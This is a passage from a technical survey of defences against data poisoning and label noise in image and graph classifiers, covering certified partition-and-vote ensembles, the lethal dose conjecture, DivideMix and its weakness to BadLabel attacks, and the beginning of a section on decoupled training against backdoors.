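where 1 − q is the lowest confidence they accept and A is the share of predictions that differ between altered copies. For a GCN on LastFMAsia, the lowest accepted confidence was 77.6% and A was 6.7%, which gives a bound of 58%. The actual error rate was 20%. If the lowest confidence is only 50%, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. ST-GPA takes a fixed number of pseudo-labels per class and sets no minimum confidence, so this bound gives it little protection when a partition's first network is poor.

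### What the joint certificate achieves

The joint certificate works on PubMed, where Gosch and colleagues used 200 to 250 partitions. Clean accuracy was about 67% with all three types of network, lower than for either attack alone. They show no edge-free baseline for the joint certificate. A suitable one would be an ensemble of MLPs with the labels split between them, because flipped labels can harm a single MLP. The ensemble would ignore the links, so the attacker could use the whole budget only on labels.

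On the smaller graphs, the shortage of both labels and links limits the method to about ten partitions, so the margin can't exceed about five. The semi-supervised steps raised clean accuracy by 15 to 20%, but almost no prediction had a certificate against even one flipped label or altered link.

The tighter certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues help most when there are few partitions, but they cover only flipped labels, not altered links.

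### Homophily, cost and real attacks

Both propagation and pseudo-edges assume homophily, the tendency of links to join nodes of the same class. Gosch and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs of 774 nodes, varying the share of links within classes from 0% to 100%. The semi-supervised steps began to help when that share reached 60% and worked well when it exceeded 70%, compared with a share of 81% in the Cora dataset.

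These thresholds may not apply to graphs with more classes. The artificial graphs had two classes, with the same number of nodes in each as Cora, so random links would already give about 50% homophily. With seven equally common classes, random links would give 14%, so a graph with 50% homophily would still be informative about class. Where links mostly join different classes, as they might between buyers and sellers, propagation would spread the wrong labels. The certificate would still be valid, but a defender would need other ways to generate pseudo-labels and links.

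Link prediction is also slow. With ε = 1, a Cora-ML partition took 1.9 seconds (about 25 minutes for 800 partitions), a PubMed partition 9.3 seconds (about two hours for 800), and an ogbn-arxiv partition 68 seconds (about 15 hours for 800). Most experiments need a much larger ε. Gosch and colleagues therefore do not consider the structure certificate practical for graphs the size of ogbn-arxiv, although the label-flipping certificate is.

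They also tried a real attack on the ensemble with 800 partitions. They used Meta-PGD to find the link changes that most harmed a single GCN, then trained the ensemble on the altered graph. The ensemble's accuracy hardly changed. Li, Pang and colleagues found something similar when they used another attack, Metattack, to make 40 changes to Cora-ML, more than PGNNCert could certify. Accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%.

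Neither result is strong evidence of how the ensemble would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Gosch and colleagues' attack was optimised against a different model, and it spread its changes over the partitions without regard to the vote. A stronger attacker would work out which partition each new link falls into and target the classifiers whose votes are easiest to change. Existing gradient-based attacks can't do this directly, because they would have to account for the partitioning and the training of hundreds of networks. Until someone designs such an attack, the gap between the ensemble's certified accuracy and its real accuracy under attack remains unknown.

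## How many partitions are needed: tighter certificates and data-efficient learners

An ordinary partition-and-vote ensemble needs at least 2r partitions to certify robustness to r poisoned items, and each extra partition leaves the base classifiers with less data. Base classifiers that learn from fewer labels, as in SS-DPA and ST-GPA, can ease this constraint. So can a tighter certificate, which can prove more robustness with the same partitions.

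### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably, then no defence with N training examples can withstand more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Beyond that limit, an attacker who knows how clean data are distributed and can insert and delete examples could make the prediction no better than a random guess. The intuition is that if the attacker poisons one example in n, a random sample of n examples, just enough to learn from, will contain about one poisoned example.

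If the conjecture is true, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor. Splitting N examples into k = N/n partitions gives each base classifier the n examples it needs. If the correct class leads its closest rival by a share Δ of the votes, the robust margin is about

$$\frac{k\Delta}{2} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}$$

A stronger defence therefore requires a learner with a smaller n. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tests DPA on a reduced-size version of ImageNet and uses the same ratio to estimate how many base classifiers a defender can train without losing accuracy.

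Suppose a learner needs 1,000 labels per partition for 60% of the base classifiers to choose the right class and 20% to choose the runner-up. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images then allow 50 partitions and a margin of 10. Using more partitions with the same learner raises the maximum possible margin but lowers accuracy, and certified robustness can fall as well. When Levine and Feizi went from 50 to 250 partitions with DPA, both clean accuracy and median certified robustness fell.

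A learner that achieves the same 60% and 20% with only 50 labels allows 1,000 partitions and a margin of 200, with no loss of clean accuracy. SS-DPA's base classifiers did even better, reaching 76% accuracy with 50 labels each, while DPA's reached 56% with 1,000 labels each. This let SS-DPA improve both clean and certified accuracy, although its certificate covers only label flipping.

Data augmentation, or training on altered copies of each image, also reduces n, and it doesn't require trusted images. Wang and colleagues replaced DPA's simple augmentation with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made policies for altering images. On CIFAR-10, the base classifiers needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the defence could use twice as many partitions and withstand about twice as many poisoned items. On traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the defence could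 withstand more than three times as many poisoned items. One of the two policies used on CIFAR-10 had been tuned on that dataset, which strictly speaking lets information pass between partitions, but a policy tuned on ImageNet worked about as well.

### Where the conjecture is proved

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simple tasks:

- **Matching clusters to classes.** A perfect feature extractor has already sorted the inputs into one cluster per class, and the learner only has to find out which class each cluster is. With K classes, this takes on the order of K examples. An attacker can swap two class labels throughout the training set, which changes about 2N/K labels and leaves no sign that the data are not clean.
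- **Memorising.** There are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner needs on the order of m examples. Each input occurs about N/m times, and the attacker only has to change those copies.
- **Separating round clouds of points.** Each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. The closer an input is to the boundary between two classes, the more examples the learner needs and the fewer the attacker has to change.

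Levine and Feizi's experiment on the digits 1 and 7, with one label per classifier, comes close to the first task. Nobody has proved the conjecture for neural networks trained on photographs, or for classification in general.

In a broader argument, Wang and colleagues also consider two possible data distributions that differ by a share δ and imply different answers for the same input. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples, while an attacker can make one look like the other by changing a share δ of the training set.

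This argument leaves a gap, because a task can require many examples even when every alternative is far from the truth. Suppose each input is 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an even number of ones. Finding the subset takes about 100 examples. But any two subsets give different labels on half of all inputs, so a learner with unlimited computing power could find the right one unless the attacker relabelled about a quarter of a large training set. The conjecture implies that relabelling about a hundredth would be enough to prevent this, so it seems to need further conditions.

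It also concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it may therefore overestimate how much an attacker can lower overall accuracy, since different test inputs may require different poison.

### Overlapping partitions and a second round of voting

Two earlier methods obtained larger certificates by changing the partitions or the vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which lets the base classifiers' training sets overlap. The defender splits the data into k × d small parts and trains k × d classifiers on d parts each. As in DPA, each classifier sees 1/k of the data and each example reaches 1/k of the classifiers. But the d classifiers that share a part seldom all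 vote for the winning class, and an attacker gains nothing by poisoning those that already vote for the rival. Counting the worst possible damage from each part therefore gives a tighter bound. With d = 32, certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but training took 32 times as much computation.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every base classifier chooses between the two leading classes. Suppose 80 classifiers give 30 votes to the winner, 20 to its rival and 30 to other classes. If the last 30 split 20 to 10 in the winner's favour in the run-off, the result is 50 to 30, and the margin can rise from 5 to as much as 10. The certificate must also cover attacks that keep the winner out of the run-off or bring in a different opponent. Adding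 the run-off to DPA raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on traffic signs. It required no extra training but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of almost 28 points over Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10. Most of that gain came from averaging 32 networks in each partition, since the run-off added at most 3.7 points to Finite Aggregation.

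### Counting the flips each classifier needs

Both methods still assume that one poisoned item can turn any classifier it reaches. Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace this assumption in a certificate against label flipping called EnsembleCert. For each base classifier i and class c, let ρ_i^c be the smallest number of flips in partition i that would make the classifier vote for c. The attacker's problem is to choose new votes that make another class win, at the lowest total cost:

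$$\min_{v}\ \sum_i \sum_c \rho_i^c\, v_i^c$$

Here v_i^c is 1 if classifier i ends up voting for class c and 0 otherwise, and each classifier has one vote. The certificate is one flip less than this minimum.

This is an integer program, and checking every combination of votes would take exponential time. Two steps make it manageable.

1. The rival only has to overtake the original winner, not every other class. If a third class ends up in front, the attacker has changed the prediction anyway, at the same cost. The minimum over all rivals therefore stays the same.
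2. Each classifier now matters only for how far it closes the gap between the winner and the rival. Moving a vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two. Moving a vote from the winner to a third class, or from a third class to the rival, closes it by one. The attacker picks at most one such move per classifier and tries to close the gap as cheaply as possible.

The second step turns the integer program into a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which a buyer picks one item from each group to meet a target at the lowest cost. The gap can't exceed the number of classifiers, so for each rival, a standard algorithm solves the problem in time proportional to the square of the number of partitions.

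Take five classifiers and three classes, A, B and C, with ties going to the earlier letter.

| Classifier | Current vote | Flips needed for B | Flips needed for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | A | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | C | 2 | 0 |

A wins with three votes to one each for B and C, so the ordinary margin is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

B is two votes behind A and loses ties, so the attacker has to make B gain three votes on A. This takes at least six flips, four to move classifier 1 to B and two to move classifier 5 to B.

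C also has to close a gap of three. The way to put it ahead of A with the fewest flips is to move classifier 2 to C, which takes three, and classifier 1 to B, which takes four. This leaves A with one vote and B and C with two each, so B wins the tie. The solution to the relaxed problem for C is therefore a win for B that takes seven flips, and the attacker could already make B win with six. Making C the actual winner takes eight.

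A successful attack needs at least six flips, so EnsembleCert certifies five, compared with one for the ordinary certificate. If a single flip could change any vote, an attack would need only two flips, and both methods would certify one.

### Where the counts come from

Finding the counts by retraining each classifier on every possible set of flipped labels would take far too long. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute them with a second method, ScaLabelCert. Like LabelCert, the earlier certificate for graphs, it treats a very wide network as a support vector machine. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

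$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, Q_{ti}$$

where y_i is a training label, Q_ti measures how similar the example is to the test input, and α_i is a weight between 0 and a cap C that the machine learns. LabelCert is slow because flipping labels can change all the learned weights. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this can't happen when C is small enough:

$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{C} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha_i = C \text{ for every } i$$

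Under this condition, raising any weight never makes the training objective worse, whatever the labels are, so every weight goes up to the cap. The prediction becomes a similarity-weighted vote over all the training labels, much like a nearest-neighbour method.

The attacker's best strategy is then to flip the labels that contribute most to the prediction. If five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and −2, the total is 8. Flipping the first brings it to 0, and flipping the second as well brings it to −6, so changing the prediction takes two flips. Sorting the contributions is enough to find the minimum number of flips, even with 50,000 labels.

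With more than two classes, a similar calculation gives an exact certificate for a single model. EnsembleCert needs the count for a particular target class, which is harder to compute exactly, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues use upper and lower bounds. These bounds were nearly equal in their experiments.

The same approach works for kernel regression, which corresponds to a very wide network trained with a squared-error loss. The contributions then depend on a regularisation strength, λ, and a larger λ makes the model less sensitive to individual labels.

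### Fewer partitions, larger certificates

With strong regularisation, splitting the data into more partitions reduced the median number of certified flips.

| Data set | λ | Few partitions | Many partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 219 flips with 10 | 173 flips with 1,000 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 356 flips with 12 | 82 flips with 1,200 |

The ordinary certificate could not exceed 5 flips with 10 partitions, or 6 with 12. As the number of partitions grows, each classifier has fewer labels and its prediction becomes easier to change. Once one flip is enough to change it, EnsembleCert gives the same result as the ordinary certificate.

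The trend reverses when regularisation is weak. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions, because a few label flips could change the prediction of even a classifier trained on thousands of labels. The reversal occurred somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the same λ for ensembles of different sizes, but a given λ has a stronger effect on a classifier trained on 50 labels than on one trained on 5,000, so tuning it for each size might have narrowed the gaps in the table.

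A single support vector machine trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had non-trivial certified accuracy with up to 1,000 labels (2%) flipped, while SS-DPA with 1,000 partitions can't certify against more than 500 flips. On the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the point where the best ensemble's had dropped to zero.

One likely reason is that an ensemble's vote records which class each classifier prefers but not by how much, so an attacker only has to push a classifier just far enough to change its preferred class. In a single model that weights all the labels by similarity, each label already has only a small influence, and the attacker has to overcome the top class's entire lead.

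### Comparison with SS-DPA

SS-DPA's median on CIFAR-10 was 392 flips, well above both 219 and 173. The 26.5% improvement that Mohgaonkar and colleagues highlight comes from comparing their own regression classifiers at 10 and 1,000 partitions, and is not measured against SS-DPA's published result.

The two medians also differ in that Levine and Feizi's covers all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues' covers only those the model classifies correctly. If a model classifies 90% of images correctly, half of those are 45% of the test set. Under Levine and Feizi's stricter definition, the figure of 219 would be the same or lower, so SS-DPA's lead would be at least as large.

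Mohgaonkar and colleagues reused Levine and Feizi's SimCLR networks, so the image features don't explain the difference. On CIFAR-10 they added an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no activation function, which amounts to a linear classifier. SS-DPA's base classifiers are linear too, but Levine and Feizi trained them in the usual way, without the heavy regularisation that made Mohgaonkar and colleagues' classifiers less sensitive to individual labels. With 50 labels each, SS-DPA's classifiers probably agreed on the right class more often than the heavily regularised ones.

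A strong certificate therefore does not always need heavy partitioning, but partitioning remains useful when a few flipped labels can change the base classifiers' predictions. The lethal dose conjecture is compatible with both results. With features good enough to learn CIFAR-10 from a few dozen labels, N/n is at least in the high hundreds, and the conjecture does not specify the constant factor.

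### The price in accuracy and the limit to wide networks

A small cap C could make the support vector machine less accurate, since it can no longer weight some examples more than others. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying C, both for ensembles and for single models trained on different amounts of data. They call the accuracy with a small C competitive, but they plot the results without stating how many points of accuracy are lost. These tests also don't vary λ, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost to the strong regularisation behind the median of 219.

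Certification is also slower. On CIFAR-10, it took about 5 seconds per test image with 50 partitions and almost two minutes with 500, whereas the ordinary certificate only requires counting votes.

ScaLabelCert's guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output differs from the support vector machine's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with high probability. This bound falls slowly, from about 0.09 times the constant at 10,000 units to 0.014 times the constant at a million. If the winning class leads by less than the difference between the two outputs, the certificate may not hold for the real network. A defender can avoid the problem by using the support vector machine or kernel regression itself as the classifier.

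*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies ordinary networks in another way, by computing bounds at each training step that contain every set of parameters an allowed attack could produce. If every network within the final bounds makes the same prediction, that prediction is certified. Mohgaonkar and colleagues used an earlier version of this method to supply the counts for EnsembleCert on a few partitions, and certified accuracy again rose well above that of the ordinary certificate. But the bounds were loose, and ScaLabelCert certified considerably more for single models on CIFAR-10.

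These EnsembleCert results cover only label flipping. EnsembleCert could also combine counts of altered images, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues say there is no efficient way to compute those counts yet. A defender who can't trust the images therefore still needs the ordinary certificate and many partitions.

### Less accuracy for pseudo-labels to recover

With fewer partitions, the defence loses less accuracy, so there is less to recover. On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA's lead over DPA in clean accuracy was 44 points with 1,000 partitions and 21 with 50. With 10 partitions, each classifier would have 5,000 labels, and the lead would probably be smaller. However, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' results with 10 partitions use features learned from all 50,000 unlabelled images, so they don't show that a defender can do without unlabelled data.

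The same should apply to graphs. Splitting Cora-ML's 843 labels into ten partitions instead of 80 would leave about 84 in each, or 12 per class. On the similar Cora network, self-training barely helped a plain GCN with 20 labels per class. But ten partitions are enough only if each classifier can withstand several flips, and LabelCert's results on CiteSeer showed that ordinary GCNs often can't.

Pseudo-labels also make label flips harder to count. ScaLabelCert requires each real label to make its own fixed contribution to the prediction, which no longer holds once a network trains on pseudo-labels, as in the ST-GPA method of Gosch and colleagues.

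Label propagation on its own meets this requirement. A node's score for a class is a sum of contributions from the real labels, and the size of each contribution depends only on the links. A defender who trusts the links could therefore use propagation as the final classifier and count the flips with ScaLabelCert's sorting method, without any partitions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not test this, and it would lower clean accuracy, because propagation is less accurate than a GCN once there are more than a handful of labels per class.

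## Two networks that correct each other's labels: DivideMix and wrong labels

SS-DPA and ST-GPA recovered accuracy lost to the defence itself. Pseudo-labels can also repair some of the damage when many training labels are wrong. The best-known method for this is *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020), which trains two networks, uses them to find labels that look wrong, and replaces those labels with pseudo-labels. The method descends from co-training, but both networks train on the same images, so it lacks the independent views that Blum and Mitchell assumed. Li, Socher and Hoi designed it for careless labelling, such as product photographs labelled automatically from nearby text, rather than for attacks.

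### How DivideMix works

A deep network trained on partly wrong labels usually learns the correct ones first. Correct labels follow patterns that many images share, whereas the network has to memorise random wrong labels one at a time. For a while, its loss is therefore lower on correctly labelled images. The loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label, so the loss is 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 3.9 when p = 0.02. Small-loss selection treats the labels with low loss as probably correct.

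DivideMix builds on it in six steps.

1. **Warm up.** Both networks train on all the labels, right and wrong. This takes 10 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.
2. **Estimate which labels are clean.** For each network, the method fits a mixture of two bell curves to the losses of all the training images. The probability that an image belongs to the curve with the lower mean, w, serves as the probability that its label is correct.
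3. **Divide the data.** Images with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the others lose them. Each network trains on the division computed from the other network's losses.
4. **Refine the remaining labels.** The method blends each label with the network's own prediction.
5. **Pseudo-label the rest.** The pseudo-label is the average of both networks' predictions over two randomly altered copies of the image.
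6. **Train with MixMatch.** This semi-supervised method blends random pairs of images, along with their labels, and trains the network on the blends.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat on every pass, for 300 passes in total. To classify a new image, DivideMix averages the two networks' predictions.

The refined label in step 4 is

$$\bar{y} = w\,y + (1-w)\,p$$

where y is the given label and p now stands for the network's predicted probabilities for all the classes. Suppose an image has the label "deer" with w = 0.8, and the network gives 30% to deer and 70% to horse. The refined label is 86% deer and 14% horse. DivideMix then sharpens it by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which gives 97% and 3%. Because w is at least 0.5, refinement can weaken a label but can't replace it with another class. A wrong label that gets into the clean set therefore stays wrong, though it may count for less.

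In step 6, a blend of 70% of one image and 30% of another gets a label mixed in the same proportions. The network's error on pseudo-labelled images is a squared difference, which has an upper limit, so a single bad pseudo-label can do only limited harm. Another term in the loss penalises putting every image in the same class, which the network might otherwise do when most labels are wrong.

### Why there are two networks

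If a single network divided its own training data, it could reinforce its own mistakes, which is the usual danger of self-training. If a mislabelled image got into the clean set, the network would learn to fit the wrong label. The image's loss would then fall, so the network would be even more likely to put it in the clean set at the next division.

A second network starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order, so it may not have fitted a wrong label that the first network has. If the second network's loss on that image is still high, DivideMix removes the label from the first network's training set. This only works for mistakes the networks don't share. The networks differ only by chance, so a wrong label that is easy for one to fit will probably be easy for the other too.

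### Recovery from random errors

Li, Socher and Hoi tested DivideMix against standard training on the same noisy labels. For symmetric noise, they replaced a given share of the labels with classes drawn at random. For asymmetric noise, they changed labels only to similar classes, such as deer to horse. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, averaged over the last ten training passes.

| Data set and noise | Standard training (%) | DivideMix (%) |
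|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 82.7 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 57.9 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 26.1 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | 16.8 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 72.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 61.8 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 37.3 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 8.8 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | 3.5 | 31.0 |

With 80% noise, the correct class is still by far the most common label among images of any one kind, which helps explain how accuracy can reach 93%. The noisy labels are drawn at random and are sometimes right, so 28% of all labels are still correct, while each of the nine wrong classes gets only 8%. An attacker who flipped the same number of labels would not spread them so evenly.

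Standard training is also a weak baseline because it doesn't blend images. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, blending alone raised accuracy from 57.9% to 77.6% without correcting any labels. The other parts of DivideMix raised it further, to 94.4%.

To see which parts mattered, Li, Socher and Hoi removed them one at a time.

| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 90% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, 90% |
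|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.7 | 75.4 | 92.1 | 31.0 |
| Two networks in training, one at test time | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.4 | 29.2 |
| One network throughout | 94.8 | 73.2 | 90.6 | 27.2 |
| No label refinement | 95.5 | 73.0 | 86.3 | 26.3 |

Co-training helps less than the method's reputation suggests. Using one network throughout lowers accuracy by up to four points, but part of that drop comes from no longer averaging predictions at test time, which helps almost any classifier. Exchanging divisions and pseudo-labels adds only 0.2 to 2 points by itself (compare the second and third rows). With random errors, one network's mistakes apparently don't compound very badly. Label refinement hardly matters at 20% noise but adds almost six points under asymmetric noise, where more wrong labels probably slip into the clean set.

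When the noise is asymmetric, the network quickly learns wrong labels, such as "horse" for some deer, even during warm-up. Most losses then fall close to zero, and the two bell curves merge. Li, Socher and Hoi had to add a penalty for confident predictions to keep the curves apart. They also used a small validation set to choose the weight on the pseudo-labels for each noise level, so a defender would need some trusted labels to do the same.

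### Where the method stands now

Newer methods are more accurate than DivideMix, mainly at high noise rates. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares best accuracies on the same benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, DivideMix scores 96.1% and XMix 97.8%. With 90% noise, DivideMix scores 76.0% and XMix 95.9% on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 they score 31.5% and 68.0%.

XMix keeps the basic procedure but also compares each image with its nearest neighbours, using features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on other images. When an image with a trusted label has neighbours with the same label, XMix adds those neighbours to the trusted set. It also bases pseudo-labels on the predictions for neighbouring images. Adding these steps to DivideMix raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% noise from 76.0% to 91.2%. Part of this gain comes from the outside images used to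 pretrain DINOv2. ProMix, an earlier method in the same comparison, reached 93.4% without XMix's additions.

DivideMix does better on ordinary human labelling mistakes. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 71.1% accuracy for DivideMix and 72.3% for its own method.

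### When wrong labels are easy to fit

A small loss indicates a correct label only if wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones. Random label errors are harder to fit, but an attacker can choose label flips that aren't.

*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct test. Its attack trains a network on the clean data for 120 passes and keeps a running score of how badly each possible label fits each image. It then selects the images with the worst-fitting alternative labels and relabels each of them with its worst-fitting class. The selected images tend to be typical members of their class, far from the boundary with any other, and the wrong labels form clusters. A network trained on correct labels would assign these wrong labels very low probability. But a network trained from scratch on the poisoned data can learn a whole cluster as a single pattern, and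 in the experiments it fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the last ten passes. In the input-dependent noise, ambiguous images are more likely to have wrong labels.

| Noise and method | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, standard training | 82.6 | 64.8 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| Random, DivideMix | 96.0 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 81.6 |
| Input-dependent, standard training | 85.2 | 74.1 | 52.2 | 28.0 |
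| Input-dependent, DivideMix | 90.8 | 82.9 | 81.2 | 47.8 |
| BadLabel, standard training | 75.3 | 55.7 | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| BadLabel, DivideMix | 82.1 | 57.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| BadLabel, Robust DivideMix | 91.8 | 86.0 | 73.3 | 25.2 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, DivideMix beats standard training by 30 points when the errors are random but by only two when they come from BadLabel. At 60% and above, it does worse than standard training because it discards correct labels and builds its pseudo-labels on the wrong ones. The results at 20% and 40% are more informative because few attackers could flip most of a data set's labels. Newer methods are not necessarily safer. ProMix scored 94.6% with 20% of the labels corrupted by BadLabel but 44.1% with 40%, well below standard training.

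Zhang and colleagues also propose Robust DivideMix as a repair. After the warm-up, it shifts every label slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The losses of BadLabel's wrong labels rise more than those of correct labels, so the two groups can be told apart again. The method does this once to choose its first clean set, and afterwards updates the division only when the losses clearly form two groups. It works much better than the original against BadLabel but is less accurate elsewhere. With 80% random noise it scored 61.0%, compared with 81.6% for the original, and with 40% asymmetric noise it scored 84.0%, compared with 93.5%. BadLabel also targets standard training, and an attacker who knew about the repair could look for wrong labels that remain hard to detect after the shift.

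XMix's neighbour checks would probably not stop BadLabel either, since the neighbours of a mislabelled image often have the same wrong label.

Wrong labels can be easy for a network to fit even when no attacker is involved. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, blurred or otherwise degraded CIFAR-10 images and had four classifiers label them. Many of the wrong labels were the same class, such as "frog" for images with heavy glass-like blur. The study tested DivideMix and Co-Teaching, a simpler method in which two networks exchange small-loss examples and ignore the rest. When added pixel noise had made about half the labels wrong, standard training on the original images scored 60.6%, DivideMix 45.8% and Co-Teaching 44.9%. When a similar share of wrong labels came from poor classifiers labelling undamaged images,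 the scores were 63.3%, 57.8% and 65.8%.

The Co-Teaching result is better evidence than the DivideMix result. In this study, DivideMix scored 15 points lower than standard training even with only 11% of labels wrong, which contradicts the other experiments and suggests a problem with its setup.

How well DivideMix works depends on which examples are mislabelled. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 25% label noise that correlated with high loss. DivideMix did well, scoring 84.8%, because it discards high-loss labels and so removes this kind of noise.

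### Malicious annotators

Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, consider an attacker who is one of several annotators and labels each image with the second most likely class. They simulated ten annotators for handwritten digits and five for photographs of house numbers, where honest annotators had error rates of about 8% and 9% respectively. In one attack a single malicious annotator supplied a very large number of labels, and in the other there were several malicious annotators. They report that both attacks defeated DivideMix and two other methods for noisy labels.

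Their own defence relies on the data owner often knowing who supplied each label. It trains a semi-supervised model of each annotator, using that person's labelled images and everyone else's images with the labels removed. Each model then predicts how its annotator would have labelled the remaining images. An algorithm for combining labels from unreliable annotators merges the real and predicted labels, and a final classifier trains on the result. This resembles a partition-and-vote ensemble with one partition per annotator, but as with PATE's student model, no certificate carries over to the final classifier.

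### Training against simulated flips

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, present FLORAL, which uses no pseudo-labels and instead trains a support vector machine while simulating an attacker. In each round, FLORAL ranks the training examples by their learned weights, which measure how strongly each example affects the boundary between classes. It flips the labels of a random half of the top-ranked examples, takes one training step on the altered labels, and then restores the original labels for the next round. This is meant to keep the boundary from depending too heavily on any few labels.

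If the data are already poisoned, some of the simulated flips change poisoned labels, and with two classes, flipping a wrong label corrects it. On a small artificial data set called Moon, FLORAL corrected 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels in this way. With a quarter of the labels poisoned, its final accuracy was 76.8%, against 71.7% for an ordinary support vector machine. On clean data, their accuracy was nearly equal.

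Bal and colleagues also tested FLORAL on film reviews, using features from the language model RoBERTa. With 40% of the most influential labels flipped, RoBERTa fell to 77.2%, while FLORAL scored 86.4%. But an ordinary support vector machine on the same features scored 85.8%, so FLORAL's simulated attacks added only 0.6 points.

On the digits 1 and 7 with a quarter of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for an ordinary support vector machine. Levine and Feizi's clustering method guarantees 95.5% accuracy on the same task with nearly 46% of the labels flipped. When the images fall into clear groups, using those groups helps far more than making the classifier more resistant to wrong labels.

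### No certificate

None of these methods comes with a proof that a prediction would stay the same after a given number of label flips. Bal and colleagues prove that FLORAL's training converges under certain conditions, but their proof doesn't cover its predictions. DivideMix trains both networks on the whole data set, so one flipped label can affect the loss curves, the division of the data, the pseudo-labels and then every prediction.

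The experiments also provide little evidence about small, targeted attacks. They measure average accuracy, and even the lowest BadLabel rate flips 10,000 labels on CIFAR-10. An attacker who wanted to change the prediction for one particular image might need only a few flips and leave average accuracy unchanged. Partition-and-vote certificates cover that case, but their limits are far below 10,000 flips (500 for SS-DPA).

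A defender who trusts the images could in principle combine the two by running DivideMix inside each partition. The vote would supply the certificate, and DivideMix might repair some labels that were already wrong. But one run on CIFAR-10 took 5.2 hours on a V100 graphics processor, so 1,000 runs would take about seven months. With only 50 labels in a partition, the networks might also learn too little during warm-up to tell right labels from wrong ones.

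## Removing suspect labels and filling them in again: decoupled training against backdoors

A backdoor barely affects clean accuracy, so a defence has to keep the model from learning the trigger more than it has to recover accuracy. If clean accuracy falls, the defence itself is usually the cause. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes DBD, which ignores all labels at first, then keeps half of them and replaces the rest with pseudo-labels. If these steps are done in the wrong order, the pseudo-labels restore the backdoor as well as the accuracy.

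### Where triggered images end up

Huang and colleagues trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images in two ways and compared the features. After ordinary supervised training, images with the trigger formed a separate cluster regardless of what they showed, because the network learns to detect a trigger that predicts the label. After training with SimCLR, the label-free method that SS-DPA also uses, a truck image with the trigger lay among the other truck images. Without labels, nothing links the trigger to the attacker's class. SimCLR also crops, recolours and blurs its copies of each image, which often damages the trigger.

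A network trained with labels learns the trigger early, so triggered images have some of the lowest losses in the data set. If the features are learned without labels, a triggered truck labelled "deer" looks like an ordinary labelling mistake and has a high loss. Small-loss selection, which DivideMix uses to find correct labels, can then work against backdoors too.

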